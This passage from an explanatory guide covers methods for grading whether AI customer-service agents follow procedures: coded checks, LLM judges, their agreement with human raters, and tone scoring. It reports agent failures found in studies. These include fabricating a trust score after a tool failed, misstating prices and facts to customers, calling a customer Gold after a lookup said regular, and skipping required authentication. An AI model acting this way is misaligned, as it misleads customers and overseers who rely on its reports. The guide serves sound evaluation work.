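$$\forall i\ \bigl(t_i = P \Rightarrow \exists j > i:\ t_j = S\bigr)$$

Run B breaks the precedence rule, and a run without the email breaks the obligation. Both orders of V and F pass, as does a repeated lookup. An agent that does nothing also passes all three rules, because it never pays a refund. If a refund is due, the test therefore needs a fourth rule requiring P.

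These rules also need to check the arguments of tool calls. If the agent verifies the customer behind order 4417 and then refunds order 4471, the run passes a rule that checks only tool names. The rule has to require an identity check for the same order. Similarly, one email after two refunds satisfies a rule that requires an email after a refund, even if the shop wants an email for each.

Code can detect a broken precedence or absence rule as soon as the agent makes the offending call, so the shop could use these rules to block a refund during the run. But it can detect a missing confirmation only after the run ends.

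### Turning a manual into checks

Writing such rules by hand for a long manual is slow, and a language model that writes them may leave some out. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the rules twice, in two different forms, and uses a solver to find where the versions disagree. A solver is a program that either finds a case that satisfies a set of logical statements or proves that none exists.

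The checks can require or forbid a call, offer alternatives and constrain order. Two of the order checks look similar but behave differently:

| Check | Meaning | No refund | Refund, identity check, second refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| `after(P, V)` | every refund has an earlier identity check | pass | **fail** |
| `precedes(V, P)` | both calls occur, and some identity check comes before some refund | **fail** | pass |

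The last column follows from how Anand and colleagues translate the checks for the solver. `precedes` needs only one pair of calls in the right order, so the second refund makes the check pass even though the agent paid the first to an unverified customer. The shop should use `after(P, V)` and add a separate check that a refund occurs.

MANTRA builds its tests as follows:

1. **Split the manual.** Software divides it into passages, and a language model marks references from one passage to another.
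2. **Pick related passages.** The software samples a few passages, favouring those that earlier tests have not covered, and the model selects the relevant tools.
3. **Write scenarios.** For each sample, the model writes four tasks with all the facts fixed. In one, an employee wants a Dell monitor, which is in stock.
4. **Write checks for each scenario.** Because the monitor is in stock, the agent has to assign a warehouse worker to fetch it and must not create a purchase order.
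5. **Describe the rules a second time.** Independently of the checks, the model writes a "world model" of the passages. It states for each tool what must be true before the call and what changes afterwards.
6. **Search for runs that the checks wrongly allow.** The solver, Z3, looks for a sequence of at most 16 calls that satisfies every check but breaks a condition in the world model.
7. **Search for checks that are too strict.** For each check, Z3 looks for a sequence that the world model permits and that only this check rejects.
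8. **Repair and repeat.** A language model decides which version is wrong and proposes a change, for up to five rounds.

In the monitor scenario, the first set of checks required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but did not specify the order. Z3 found that the sequence *assign worker, check inventory* satisfied these checks, even though the world model required the agent to check the inventory before assigning anyone. The repair added `precedes(check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker)`, which excluded that sequence.

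The search for overly strict checks would also help the shop. Suppose the model had written a check that V must come before F. The world model would allow either order, so Z3 would return F, V, P, S as a run that only this check rejects. A language model would then decide whether to delete the check.

After a test, code grades each trace without a language model. The agent passes if its calls satisfy every check. In one airline cabin-safety test, a passenger refuses to stow his bag and swears at a flight attendant. Of the nine checks, four require specific calls, three set their order, and two forbid the agent from restraining the passenger or requesting law enforcement.

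The solver shows only that the two versions agree for runs of up to 16 calls. Both could still be wrong, because GPT-5.4 wrote both and could misread a passage the same way twice. Anand and colleagues read all the tests that passed the automatic validation and found no such case. But they don't compare MANTRA's verdicts on agents' runs with those of independent experts, so its false-pass and false-fail rates are unknown.

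### What the 285 tasks showed

The pipeline generated 703 scenarios from six manuals, and the benchmark includes 285 of them. The retail, airline and telecom manuals come from τ²-bench. The other three cover cabin safety, company purchasing and a doctor's work in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. The longest manual has 16,644 words and 148 tools.

Anand and colleagues discarded scenarios that were still disputed after five rounds. They observed that such disputes arise mainly where the manual is ambiguous. The finished benchmark therefore probably contains fewer ambiguous rules than the manuals do, and an agent's score on it is weak evidence of how the agent handles ambiguous ones.

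Six models attempted each task five times. None came close to full compliance, though most were small models and the list did not include the strongest of 2026. On the telecom tasks, the best was GPT-5.4-mini, which passed 56.8 percent of single attempts. It succeeded in all five attempts on 45.2 percent of the tasks. Across all six domains, the models failed 10,895 checks:

| Reason for the failure | Share of failed checks |
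|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| A call that an order check refers to was missing | 18% |
| The agent made both calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent satisfied none of the alternatives | 1% |

Run B made all the right calls in the wrong order, a mistake that belongs to the 2 percent. Much more often, the agents skipped a step, typically a lookup. In one retail task, a customer wants to swap an item, but the order's status no longer allows changes. In each of its five attempts, Qwen3.6:36B, the strongest model overall, made six lookups, found that the order could not be changed and left it alone. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it in all five attempts.

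These are shares of checks, not runs, and one mistake can fail several checks. If the refund agent never verified the customer, it would fail both `call(V)` and `precedes(V, P)`. The table doesn't show how many order checks the agents passed, so the 2 percent is not the rate at which they get the order wrong. For a shop with a similar agent, the table still suggests testing for missing steps first. A precedence rule for refunds catches both mistakes, since it fails whether the identity check came late or never happened.

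### A step in name only

Suppose `verify_identity` returns "identity not confirmed" and the agent pays the refund anyway. The calls are still V, F, P, S, in the right order, and every check on names and arguments passes. MANTRA's checks don't inspect results either. They work because each scenario fixes the facts in advance, so a test with an impostor can forbid the refund. For live conversations, the shop's rule has to require a successful identity check before every refund.

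Parallel calls cause a similar problem. An agent can request V and P in the same message, so that V comes first in the list but P doesn't wait for its result. UiPath acknowledges that its order score doesn't consider parallel execution. A stricter rule would require that the identity check returned before the agent requested the refund.

It is harder to check in code whether the agent used what it looked up. An agent may fetch the refund policy, ignore it and pay the correct amount by luck. Schabert and Peters looked for an extreme form of this, in which agents skipped the procedure and still answered correctly. In a domain that requires checks on business customers, between 31 and 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs that used none of the prescribed tools, and grading the answers alone would have passed all of these runs.

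The paper's own measure of adherence is lenient. A run counts as adherent if it calls at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any arguments. Run B would count, and so would a run that issues a refund without checking identity, because it makes three of the four expected calls.

The choice of threshold affects Schabert and Peters's main result. They tested whether agents follow a procedure better if software gives them one step at a time, releasing the next only after the agent reports finishing the current one. By the lenient measure, adherence rose for all four models, from 76–95 percent to 95–99 percent. When they required every expected tool, adherence fell for two of the models, from 87 to 84 percent for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83 percent for Kimi K2.5.

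### Vague conditions and spoken requirements

A check written in code needs an exact condition, and manuals often don't provide one. The purchasing manual in MANTRA has one rule for hardware that arrives in under seven days and another for hardware that takes longer than seven, so whoever writes the check has to decide what happens at exactly seven days.

In the cabin-safety test, the manual reserves the most severe category for passengers who disrupt a crew member's duties, injure someone or make a credible threat. The passenger in the test swears at a flight attendant while his bag partly blocks the aisle, and whether this disrupts her duties is a matter of judgement. The checks forbid restraint and law enforcement, which implies that it doesn't. Code will apply that judgement identically to every run, even if it is wrong.

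Free text is a problem for these checks, as it was for reference calls. Anand and colleagues removed checks that required an exact delivery address, because a check for "London, UK" would have rejected "London, United Kingdom". They also found no way to express the rule that the crew should not tell passengers about a bomb threat. Forbidding every announcement would be too broad, and forbidding a particular sentence would be useless because the agent could phrase the news differently.

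Some steps don't involve a tool call. If the shop's policy requires the customer to agree to a refund before the agent pays it, the agent's question and the customer's answer are both in the conversation. Code could search the agent's messages for "do you confirm", but that would fail an agent that asked "Shall I go ahead?" and pass one that asked the customer to confirm her address.

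## Using a language model to judge compliance with written instructions

A language model can recognise "Shall I go ahead?" as a request for consent, which a search for fixed words cannot do. It can also read prose, which is how most businesses record their rules, whether in a system prompt or in a standard operating procedure (SOP), a document that tells staff how to do a recurring job. But people usually write such documents for colleagues who know the work, and leave out what those colleagues already know.

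*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta et al., 2025) includes an example from a Texas health centre's patient-registration procedure. Step 4 requires staff to verify all insurance coverage three to seven days before the appointment and allows them to do so again on the day. Step 6 requires them to verify insurance information and enter it in the clinic's system before the patient checks in. Neither step explains how to verify coverage or why there are two checks. Suppose an agent verifies the coverage five days ahead and immediately enters it in the system. A clerk would probably know whether that is enough, but a grader has to choose an interpretation, and under one interpretation the run fails because the second check is missing.

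SOP-Bench itself avoids this choice by scoring results. Its first version has 1,811 tasks based on ten procedures, which a language model wrote under the supervision of human experts. The benchmark compares the agent's final answer with the correct one and reports two rates:

$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{task success rate} = \frac{n_a}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $n_c$ the number that the agent marked as complete and $n_a$ the number it got right. The two can be far apart. On patient intake, one of the two agents tested completed all 90 tasks and got none right. Overall, the agents succeeded on 27 and 48 percent of tasks. Both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For newer models, Schabert and Peters cite success rates of 72.4 percent (Claude 4 Opus) and 63.3 percent (Claude 4.5 Sonnet).

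A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent followed the procedure. In the content-moderation tasks, the tool that calculates a user's trust score sometimes failed, and the agent made up a number between 0 and 100. If that number led to the right decision, the task would count as a success. A grader has to compare the trace with the written procedure to catch this.

### How AgentPex grades a trace

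Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a Microsoft Research tool that does this with language models at nearly every stage. It works as follows:

1. Software converts the trace to a common format with three parts: the system prompt, the tool schemas and the list of messages, including tool calls and their results.
2. A language model extracts rules from the prompt and the schemas, with a separate request for each type of rule in the table below. It may extract only what the text states explicitly, and it returns an empty list if it finds nothing.
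3. From the customer's request, a model predicts which tool calls the agent should make and, if the starting database is available, how the database should look at the end.
4. Seven LLM judges each score one aspect of the run from 0 to 100. Six of them compare the trace with one of the rule lists or predictions, and the seventh checks whether the conversation supports each argument. Every judge makes a checklist, looks for evidence in the trace, sorts violations by severity and converts them to a score. One severe violation typically leaves between 50 and 70 points.
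5. Software combines the seven scores.

| Type of rule | What it covers | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | wording, format, refusals, requests for confirmation | messages are "warm, plain, no blame" |
| Transition | the order of steps, or steps that may not occur together | verify identity before a refund |
| Forbidden edge | a tool call that may not follow a certain other call | no second refund after the first |
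| Argument | types and limits of arguments | a refund of at most 100 dollars |

The total is a weighted average with a cap. If $S_i$ is the score from judge $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $C$ the set of critical judges, then

$$S = \min\left(\min_{c \in C} S_c,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right).$$

Critical judges have weight 3, important ones 2 and the rest 1. The output judge and the judge of the predicted plan are always critical. The judges of transition rules and argument rules count as important. The final-state judge normally has weight 1 but becomes critical if the run ended badly.

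The cap stops good scores elsewhere from hiding a serious failure, but only for critical rule types. These don't include transition rules, such as the shop's identity rule. Suppose the transition judge gives Run B 60 points for the late identity check and all the other judges give 100. Sharma and colleagues don't state a weight for the forbidden-edge judge or the judge that checks whether the conversation supports each argument. If both have weight 1, the average is 94, and the cap doesn't lower it. In Run D, even if the output judge takes off only 20 points for the reproach, the cap limits the total to 80. The shop would then see a lower score for an unfriendly sentence than for a payment to an unverified customer. The plan judge might also mark Run B down, but that would depend on a model's prediction, not on the shop's rule.

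A trace takes about nine model calls, 139 seconds and two cents to evaluate, which is acceptable for a nightly review.

### An airline customer with too many bookings

Sharma and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a conversation from τ²-bench. Sophia, a customer, has seven flight reservations and suspects that she made some by mistake. The agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looks up all seven, points out the conflicts and cancels the two that she names. The database ends in the expected state, so τ²-bench gives the run a full score.

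AgentPex extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules from the airline's instructions. Four times, the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. The output judge also found four minor breaches of style. One was the agent's remark that Sophia's itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke the rule against subjective comments. The agent also hadn't looked up the reservations again after cancelling them. AgentPex used the lowest critical score, the output judge's 85, as the run's total.

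The complaint about the missing lookup is weaker than the other two. Sharma and colleagues cite no sentence in the airline's policy that requires the lookup. A model added the step to the predicted plan, and AgentPex then flagged the agent for departing from a plan it was never given. Looking again after a cancellation may be good practice, since the cancellation can fail without an error message, but an airline that wants this step should include it in the instructions.

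### What lies behind the 83 percent

The study covers 424 traces from three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 140 of them, and 58 of these had a perfect τ² score. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58, or 83 percent.

Violations of one rule account for nearly all of that figure. Of 723 flagged instances, 449 were text sent alongside a tool call, and these occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 traces. Only 12 traces had none, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect traces contained one. That leaves at most two of the 48 flawed traces with only other kinds of violation.

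Breaking a rule against putting text and a tool call in the same message is often harmless, because the customer just reads "I'll proceed with cancelling" while the tool runs. It can matter if the operator's software drops text sent with a call. It matters more if the text announces a result that the agent doesn't have yet. If the refund agent writes "Your 84 dollars are on their way" in the same message that calls `process_refund`, and the payment fails, the customer has received false information. Code can find every message that contains both text and a call, so a judge model would only have to decide whether the text presents the action as done.

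Counting breaches also makes models harder to compare. o4-mini never sent text with a tool call and had the highest transition score, 80.6 against 59.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it was also the only model that skipped required authentication before changing an account, which it did seven times. For a shop, those seven breaches would be worse than a large number of progress notes sent with tool calls.

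Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a model extracting rules may classify the ban on including text with tool calls as both a transition rule and an output rule. Two judges then penalise the same message for the same breach, and because the output judge is critical, the duplicate can also lower the cap.

The researchers tested whether the scores were meaningful by comparing the output score with the benchmark's pass-or-fail result. Runs that failed τ²-bench averaged 56.9 and runs that passed averaged 70.2, and the AUROC was 68 on a 0-to-100 scale. Part of this link is built in, because the output judge is prompted to treat a violation as more severe if it affects the final outcome, so a failed run loses more points for the same kind of mistake.

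### Checking what the agent read, said and did

A progress note does little damage, but a wrong price can cost a customer money without leaving any mark on the final database. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, look for failures of this second kind. Their method, which they developed at the travel-technology company Amadeus, is called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It makes four comparisons:

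| Check | What has to agree | A refund run that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | the agent's actions and the policy | refunds 140 dollars despite the limit of 100 |
| Policy faithfulness | statements about the policy and the policy itself | demands a receipt that no rule requires |
| Execution consistency | statements about actions and the actual calls | reports sending an email but never calls the tool |
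| Data faithfulness | facts in the messages and the tool results | quotes 48 dollars when the tool returned 84 |

The promised but never issued 20-dollar voucher, which passes a comparison of databases, would fail on execution consistency. Two further checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every question. An LLM judge, GPT-5, marks each of the six as 1 or 0. (It also marks tone, but every model got full marks, so tone plays no part in what follows.) The gated score multiplies the benchmark's verdict $U$ by all six marks:

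$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \dots \times I_6.$$

Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that passes the benchmark but fails any of the six checks. They ran each task of the original τ-bench four times:

| Agent | Domain | Success | Gated success | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
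| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes contained a hidden violation, and gated pass^4 fell to between 2 and 24 percent. The gate also changed the ranking in retail, moving Mistral-Large-3 from ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking to behind it.

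Newer models have replaced all those in this study and in Sharma and colleagues' study, so the percentages are poor evidence about the agents a shop would deploy in late 2026. They are better evidence of how much a final-state benchmark misses and how the graders behave.

A gate this strict magnifies the judge's mistakes. To count towards gated pass^4, a task must pass all six checks in each of four runs, or 24 checks in total. If every check wrongly failed 2 percent of flawless runs, independently of the others, a flawless agent would have a gated pass^4 of $0.98^{24}$, or about 62 percent. The gate also penalises an inaccurate remark about baggage as heavily as an unauthorised payment. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk as a next step.

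### The 131 airline cases

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed 124 of them, between 94 and 95 percent for each model. In one of the seven they rejected, the judge had misread a refusal as an approval.

Some of the confirmed cases would have cost a customer or the airline money:

- Mistral-Large-3 quoted 69 dollars for an upgrade, got the customer's agreement and charged 209.
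- Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight that left at 11 p.m.
- GPT-5 looked up a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member and received the answer "regular". It then handed her over to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member.

All three runs got full marks from τ-bench because the final database was as expected. A coded precedence rule would also have passed them, since the calls were in the right order. Only a grader that compares the messages with the tool results can find such errors, which is the best argument for using a language model here.

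The review also exposed faults in the benchmark, including several in one case. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. GPT-5 refused to cancel it, change the flight or add insurance. It then offered her a new booking for 186 dollars, and she accepted. The simulated customer had put the marker that ends the conversation into the same message, so the agent never got to make the booking, and the run passed. If the agent had booked the flight, the run would have failed, because the database comparison required an unchanged database. Yet the booking would have met the task's plain-language goals, which forbid only cancelling or changing the old reservation. Cao and colleagues still count the case as corrupt, because the agent had earlier tried to transfer the customer against her explicit wishes.

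Human review didn't remove every inconsistency. In that conversation, the researchers describe GPT-5's refusal to add insurance after booking as correct. But when Mistral-Large-3 told the same simulated customer that she could add insurance only at the time of booking, they counted it as a false statement about the policy. The two statements mean the same thing, so one of the verdicts is wrong. Mistral's run would have been corrupt anyway because the agent also invented a flight, but a team that tracked policy faithfulness on its own would have recorded a wrong verdict.

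The researchers read only the runs that the judge had flagged, which were 131 of the three models' 296 successful airline runs. Nobody checked the other 165 for violations that the judge had missed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher than reported.

Along with the policy and the transcript, the judge also received the benchmark's ground truth for the task, which a deployed grader would not have. This probably makes unauthorised actions easier to notice, but it may also lead the judge to fault legitimate actions that the test's author didn't foresee. It also weakens one of the validation tests. The researchers confirmed about 90 percent of the flags for unnecessary or forbidden actions by checking whether the agent had made calls outside the expected list, but the judge may have based its flags on that same list. In a separate check of 150 randomly chosen assessments covering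 other types of error, humans confirmed 134 (89 percent). The judge has not been tested on live conversations without an answer key.

### Judging an agent against its own plan

When there is no written procedure, the agent's own plan can serve as the standard. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this, Agent GPA (short for goal, plan and action), developed at the data company Snowflake. One judge assesses whether the plan suits the goal, and another assesses whether the agent's actions follow the plan. Other judges assess the result, logical consistency, efficiency, the choice of tools and the individual tool calls.

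An agent can follow a bad plan faithfully. If the refund agent plans to pay first and verify afterwards, Run B gets full marks for plan adherence. The plan-quality judge or the consistency judge, which also looks at the system instructions, would have to catch the mistake. Many customer-service agents never write a plan, so the adherence judge has nothing to compare their steps with.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on 117 traces of a research agent in which experts had marked 570 errors. They used half of the traces to develop the prompts. On the other half, the specialised judges together identified 267 of 281 errors (95 percent), while a single judge that had to find every kind of error identified 154 (55 percent). The specialised judges also gave the correct location in the trace for 241 of the 281 errors (86 percent).

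The individual judges were less precise. The plan-adherence judge caught 57 of the 64 errors that human annotators had assigned to it, but it also flagged 54 errors of other kinds, which gives a precision of 0.51. The plan-quality judge had only 15 errors to find, and its precision was 0.37. These figures count only the 281 known errors. A judge that flagged a correct step would not lose precision, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms came with the 95 percent.

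Agreement on scores varied widely too. On a three-point scale, the plan-adherence judge matched the human annotator's score on 86 percent of traces and the efficiency judge on 36 percent. Yet when the researchers repeated the grading five times, the efficiency judge's scores were the steadiest of the six judges', with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several ratings) of 0.93. The researchers tried only the consistency and efficiency judges on 17 traces from Snowflake's own data agent, where average agreement was 82 percent.

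### Invented, misread and missing rules

AgentPex's judges can only be as good as the rules that a model has extracted, a problem that Agent GPA largely avoids. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), a study of turning policy documents into machine-readable rules, warns that language models can produce rules that are plausible but wrong.

Sharma and colleagues checked a small sample by hand. The system prompt fully supported nine of ten extracted rules, and the other lacked a condition. Nine of ten passages from the prompt had a matching rule, and the missing rule concerned data formatting.

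Omitting a condition from an extracted rule can do as much harm as inventing a rule. If the shop's prompt requires a manager's approval for refunds over 100 dollars, but the extracted rule requires it for all refunds, every correct 84-dollar refund made without approval will fail the check. One of AgentPex's sample rules also looks doubtful. It forbids a cancellation after the agent has sent a compensation certificate. The stated reason is that a refund must follow verification, but neither the cancellation tool nor the certificate tool verifies anything.

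Translating each rule back into English can catch such errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that writes every extracted rule as an English sentence and uses a separate model call to check whether the source states it. A person then reviews the rules that fail. This should catch the rule that requires a manager's approval for all refunds. It can't find rules that the model failed to extract, however, so someone also has to search the prompt for passages that have no corresponding rule.

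*TellOnce* (2026), on coding agents, adds a test before a rule comes into use. A model writes examples that comply with the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a second model call labels them without seeing the intended labels. The system activates the check only if the two sets of labels match and the check gives the right result on every example. Code checks simple rules, and an LLM judge checks rules that need interpretation. Rules that remain ambiguous stay inactive, as the two insurance checks in the Texas procedure probably would until someone at the clinic explained them.

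### How the verdicts compare with people's

Humans have only briefly checked AgentPex's flags. Annotators reviewed 15 of the output judge's verdicts on telecom traces and found no false alarms among the 13 that reported a violation. With so few cases, the true share of false alarms could be as high as one in five. The annotators also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, and they did not review the transition judge, which checks compliance with rules like the shop's identity check.

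Larger comparisons give less reason for confidence. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares an LLM judge's labels for 120 τ²-bench runs with labels agreed on by two people. After weighting for how the runs were sampled, the judge matched the human labels on policy compliance in 67.2 percent of runs when it was not given the policy document and 67.1 percent when it was. Calling every run compliant would have matched 68.8 percent. In 11 runs, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, and the judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. A stronger judge passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

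The human labels were uncertain, with a kappa of only 0.31 on policy compliance even after the two annotators had met to align their criteria. The judge also gave one verdict on the entire run, whereas AgentPex assesses one type of rule at a time. Im's result is therefore not a direct test of AgentPex, but it shows that pasting the policy into a judge's prompt can achieve very little.

People agree much more when the question is narrow. In *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labeled 208 instances of four specific rules for a flight-booking agent, such as obtaining explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and reached a kappa of 0.985. Both annotators were authors of the study, which may have raised their agreement. The LLM judge matched their consensus in only 39.6 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.08. On the confirmation rule, every violation it reported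 was a false alarm. The agent rarely booked or changed anything in these conversations, so there was seldom an action to confirm.

The researchers had used this judge to train a model that plays customers and tries to provoke violations. In one training run, the judge's flags on the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, and a check in code confirmed none of them. They then rescored their results with code for all four rules, although they accept that code may miss violations that depend on meaning.

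Judges do better on questions of fact. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, skip extracting rules and have people write a checklist of yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the research agent used a code interpreter to add up racing drivers' points. GPT-4.1 got the right total without using one, but lost marks for skipping the step. Across 20 tasks with 133 such questions, the judge's answers matched human ones in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Code could answer many of these questions by searching the trace for a tool name, which partly explains the high agreement. The drawback is that someone has to write a checklist for every task.

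Long traces are difficult to judge even when the instructions are clear. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, judges had more trouble with instruction following than with narrower checks, because they had to track everything a coding agent did across long logs. Newer models don't necessarily solve this. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 labelled 30 runs from the ClawsBench benchmark. It agreed with the human labels on 24 runs (kappa 0.14) but found only one of the five violations. Five violations are too few for a firm estimate, but relying on such a committee to find rare breaches would be a considerable risk.

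For the consent rule, the shop can narrow the judge's task by using code to find each `process_refund` call and extract the messages before it. The judge then only has to check whether the agent named the amount and the customer agreed to it. If there was no refund, code can skip the check, which would have prevented most of the false alarms that Mishra and colleagues found on their confirmation rule.

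## Turning a tone instruction into a score

The refund agent's tone instruction, "warm, plain, no blame", has no reference reply to compare messages against. A team first has to work out what the instruction requires, then choose a grader that can detect it.

Tone is how a message sounds, apart from the information in it. "Refund issued: $84" and "Your 84 dollars are on their way back to you" give the customer the same information in different tones. If the agent wrote the friendlier sentence with 48 dollars in it, a tone grader should still pass it, and the check on `process_refund` should catch the wrong amount.

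Metrics that compare wording tend not to separate changes in style from changes in content. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) studied style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style without changing its content. Their 500 test samples included rewrites that changed the style a great deal but kept the content, and others that stayed close to the original wording but contained an error. People rated how well each rewrite kept the content. BLEU, a common measure of word overlap, had a correlation of −0.17 with these ratings, so it slightly favoured the rewrites that people rated lower. An LLM judge (Llama 3 70B) that received the intended style in its prompt reached 0.82. A shop that scored replies by their similarity to a reference reply could have the same problem as with BLEU.

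Empathy is harder to separate from tone. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study of workplace emails, defines empathy as how far an email shows an attempt to understand the recipient and help with their concern. It counts empathy and formality as tone, and tact as content. But an offer of help is also content, and a warm, cheerful message can still ignore the customer's problem, so a shop that wants empathy should test for it separately.

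Persona covers who the agent pretends to be or whose habits it imitates. In *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write headlines, titles and tweets the way particular users would. They scored the requested style and the fit with the user separately, because they found that a style instruction can suppress the user's own way of writing.

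### Three claims in one instruction

A message can be warm without being plain, and plain without being free of blame. Each part of the instruction therefore needs its own criterion, which a reader can check by pointing to words in the message:

- *Warm:* the message acknowledges what went wrong for the customer and expresses regret or sympathy.
- *Plain:* a customer who knows nothing about the shop's systems can understand every sentence at first reading.
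- *No blame:* no sentence states or implies that the customer caused the problem or made it worse.

Run A ended with "I'm sorry the lamp arrived broken. Your 84 dollars are on their way back to you." Run D ended with "If you had opened the parcel on the day it came, this would have been quicker."

| Criterion | Run A | Run D |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | pass: "I'm sorry the lamp arrived broken" | **fail**: no regret or sympathy |
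| Plain | pass | pass |
| No blame | pass | **fail**: implies that the customer caused a delay |

If the agent had put Run A's apology before the reproach, the message would fail only on blame. A judge asked only whether the tone is good might let the apology make up for the reproach.

Another team could define the same words differently. Song and colleagues' "warm" style calls for gentle jokes and uplifting comedy, and their rubric gives low scores to serious text. Run A would probably get 2 out of 5, although jokes would suit few customers with a broken lamp. The right tone can also vary from case to case. Anthropic's guide to building tests suggests 100 customer inquiries, each with its own target tone. An angry customer demanding a refund for a third botched order should get an empathetic reply.

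### Word lists and readability limits

The simplest graders count features of the text, such as listed phrases. A word list for blame might include "your fault", "you should have" and "if you had". It would catch Run D, but it would also flag "If you had trouble with the label, I can send another." It would miss "Most customers check their parcels when they arrive", which reproaches the customer without using any of the listed phrases.

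For plainness, a team can limit the length of messages or use a readability formula. The Flesch reading-ease score is

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}},$$

and higher scores mean easier text. Run D's reproach has 16 words and 19 syllables in one sentence, which gives about 90. Run A's reply has 16 words and 22 syllables in two sentences, which gives about 82. Both are easy to read, and the reproach is the easier of the two. The formula also can't tell that "Your RMA is open" would puzzle most customers.

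A team should compare any such count with people's ratings before using it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, did this for several counts, averaged by model. Word count had a correlation of 0.44 with how wordy people found the models, and a list of disclaimers reached 0.41. But models that used more phrases from a list of refusals tended to strike people as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42), so Contreras discarded that list.

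Counts still work well for enforcing exact rules. If the shop bans exclamation marks or wants replies under 80 words, code will apply the rule perfectly at almost no cost.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Researchers have trained classifiers for formality, politeness and sentiment, and these classifiers cost less to run than a large LLM judge. But Pauli and colleagues note that each style needs its own training data, and that a classifier's output doesn't measure how strong the style is. Nobody sells a classifier for "warm, plain, no blame", so the shop would have to label examples and train one.

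An existing classifier may also fail badly on new text. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh et al., 2026) tested two formality classifiers on sentences that human raters had judged clearly formal or clearly informal. A classifier for one language got 91.2 percent right. A multilingual one labelled every sentence formal, so it was right only on the 17.5 percent that were formal.

The same behaviour would have looked like success on a test set of mostly formal sentences. Yu and colleagues also ran a classifier on about 100,000 sentences that GYAFC, a standard formality dataset, labels as formal, and it agreed with 91.1 percent of the labels. They credit this classifier to the same earlier work as the multilingual one. If it is the same model, we can learn little about the sentences from the 91.1 percent, because a classifier that always answers "formal" would score 100 percent on them.

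The shop would also need to decide which level of formality it wants. Yu and colleagues distinguish three:

- *Informal:* slang, emojis, interjections, non-standard spelling.
- *Casual:* contractions and direct address, but clean grammar.
- *Formal:* hedging, abstract nouns and passive constructions.

The phrases "I'm sorry" and "your 84 dollars" make Run A's wording casual, which suits an instruction to be plain. A classifier that measures formality would give a higher score to a more formal version, such as "It appears that the item was damaged in transit".

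Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, compared a trained classifier with LLM judges on two kinds of rewriting. One turned positive statements into negative ones or the reverse, and the other removed toxic language. The table shows how closely each grader's scores followed people's ratings of whether the style had changed as intended (Pearson correlation):

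| Grader | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Toxicity, English | Toxicity, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, rating scale | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, yes/no | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating scale | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes/no | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

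GPT-4 beat the classifier everywhere, but the small Llama model never did. Replacing a classifier with a cheap judge can therefore make scores worse.

### Three ways to question an LLM judge

A judge can answer yes or no to a criterion, rate a message on a scale, or compare two messages. In Mukherjee and colleagues' results, the stronger judge did better with a scale, and the weaker one did better with yes/no answers. Yes/no answers don't show degrees, which limits their correlation with ratings that do.

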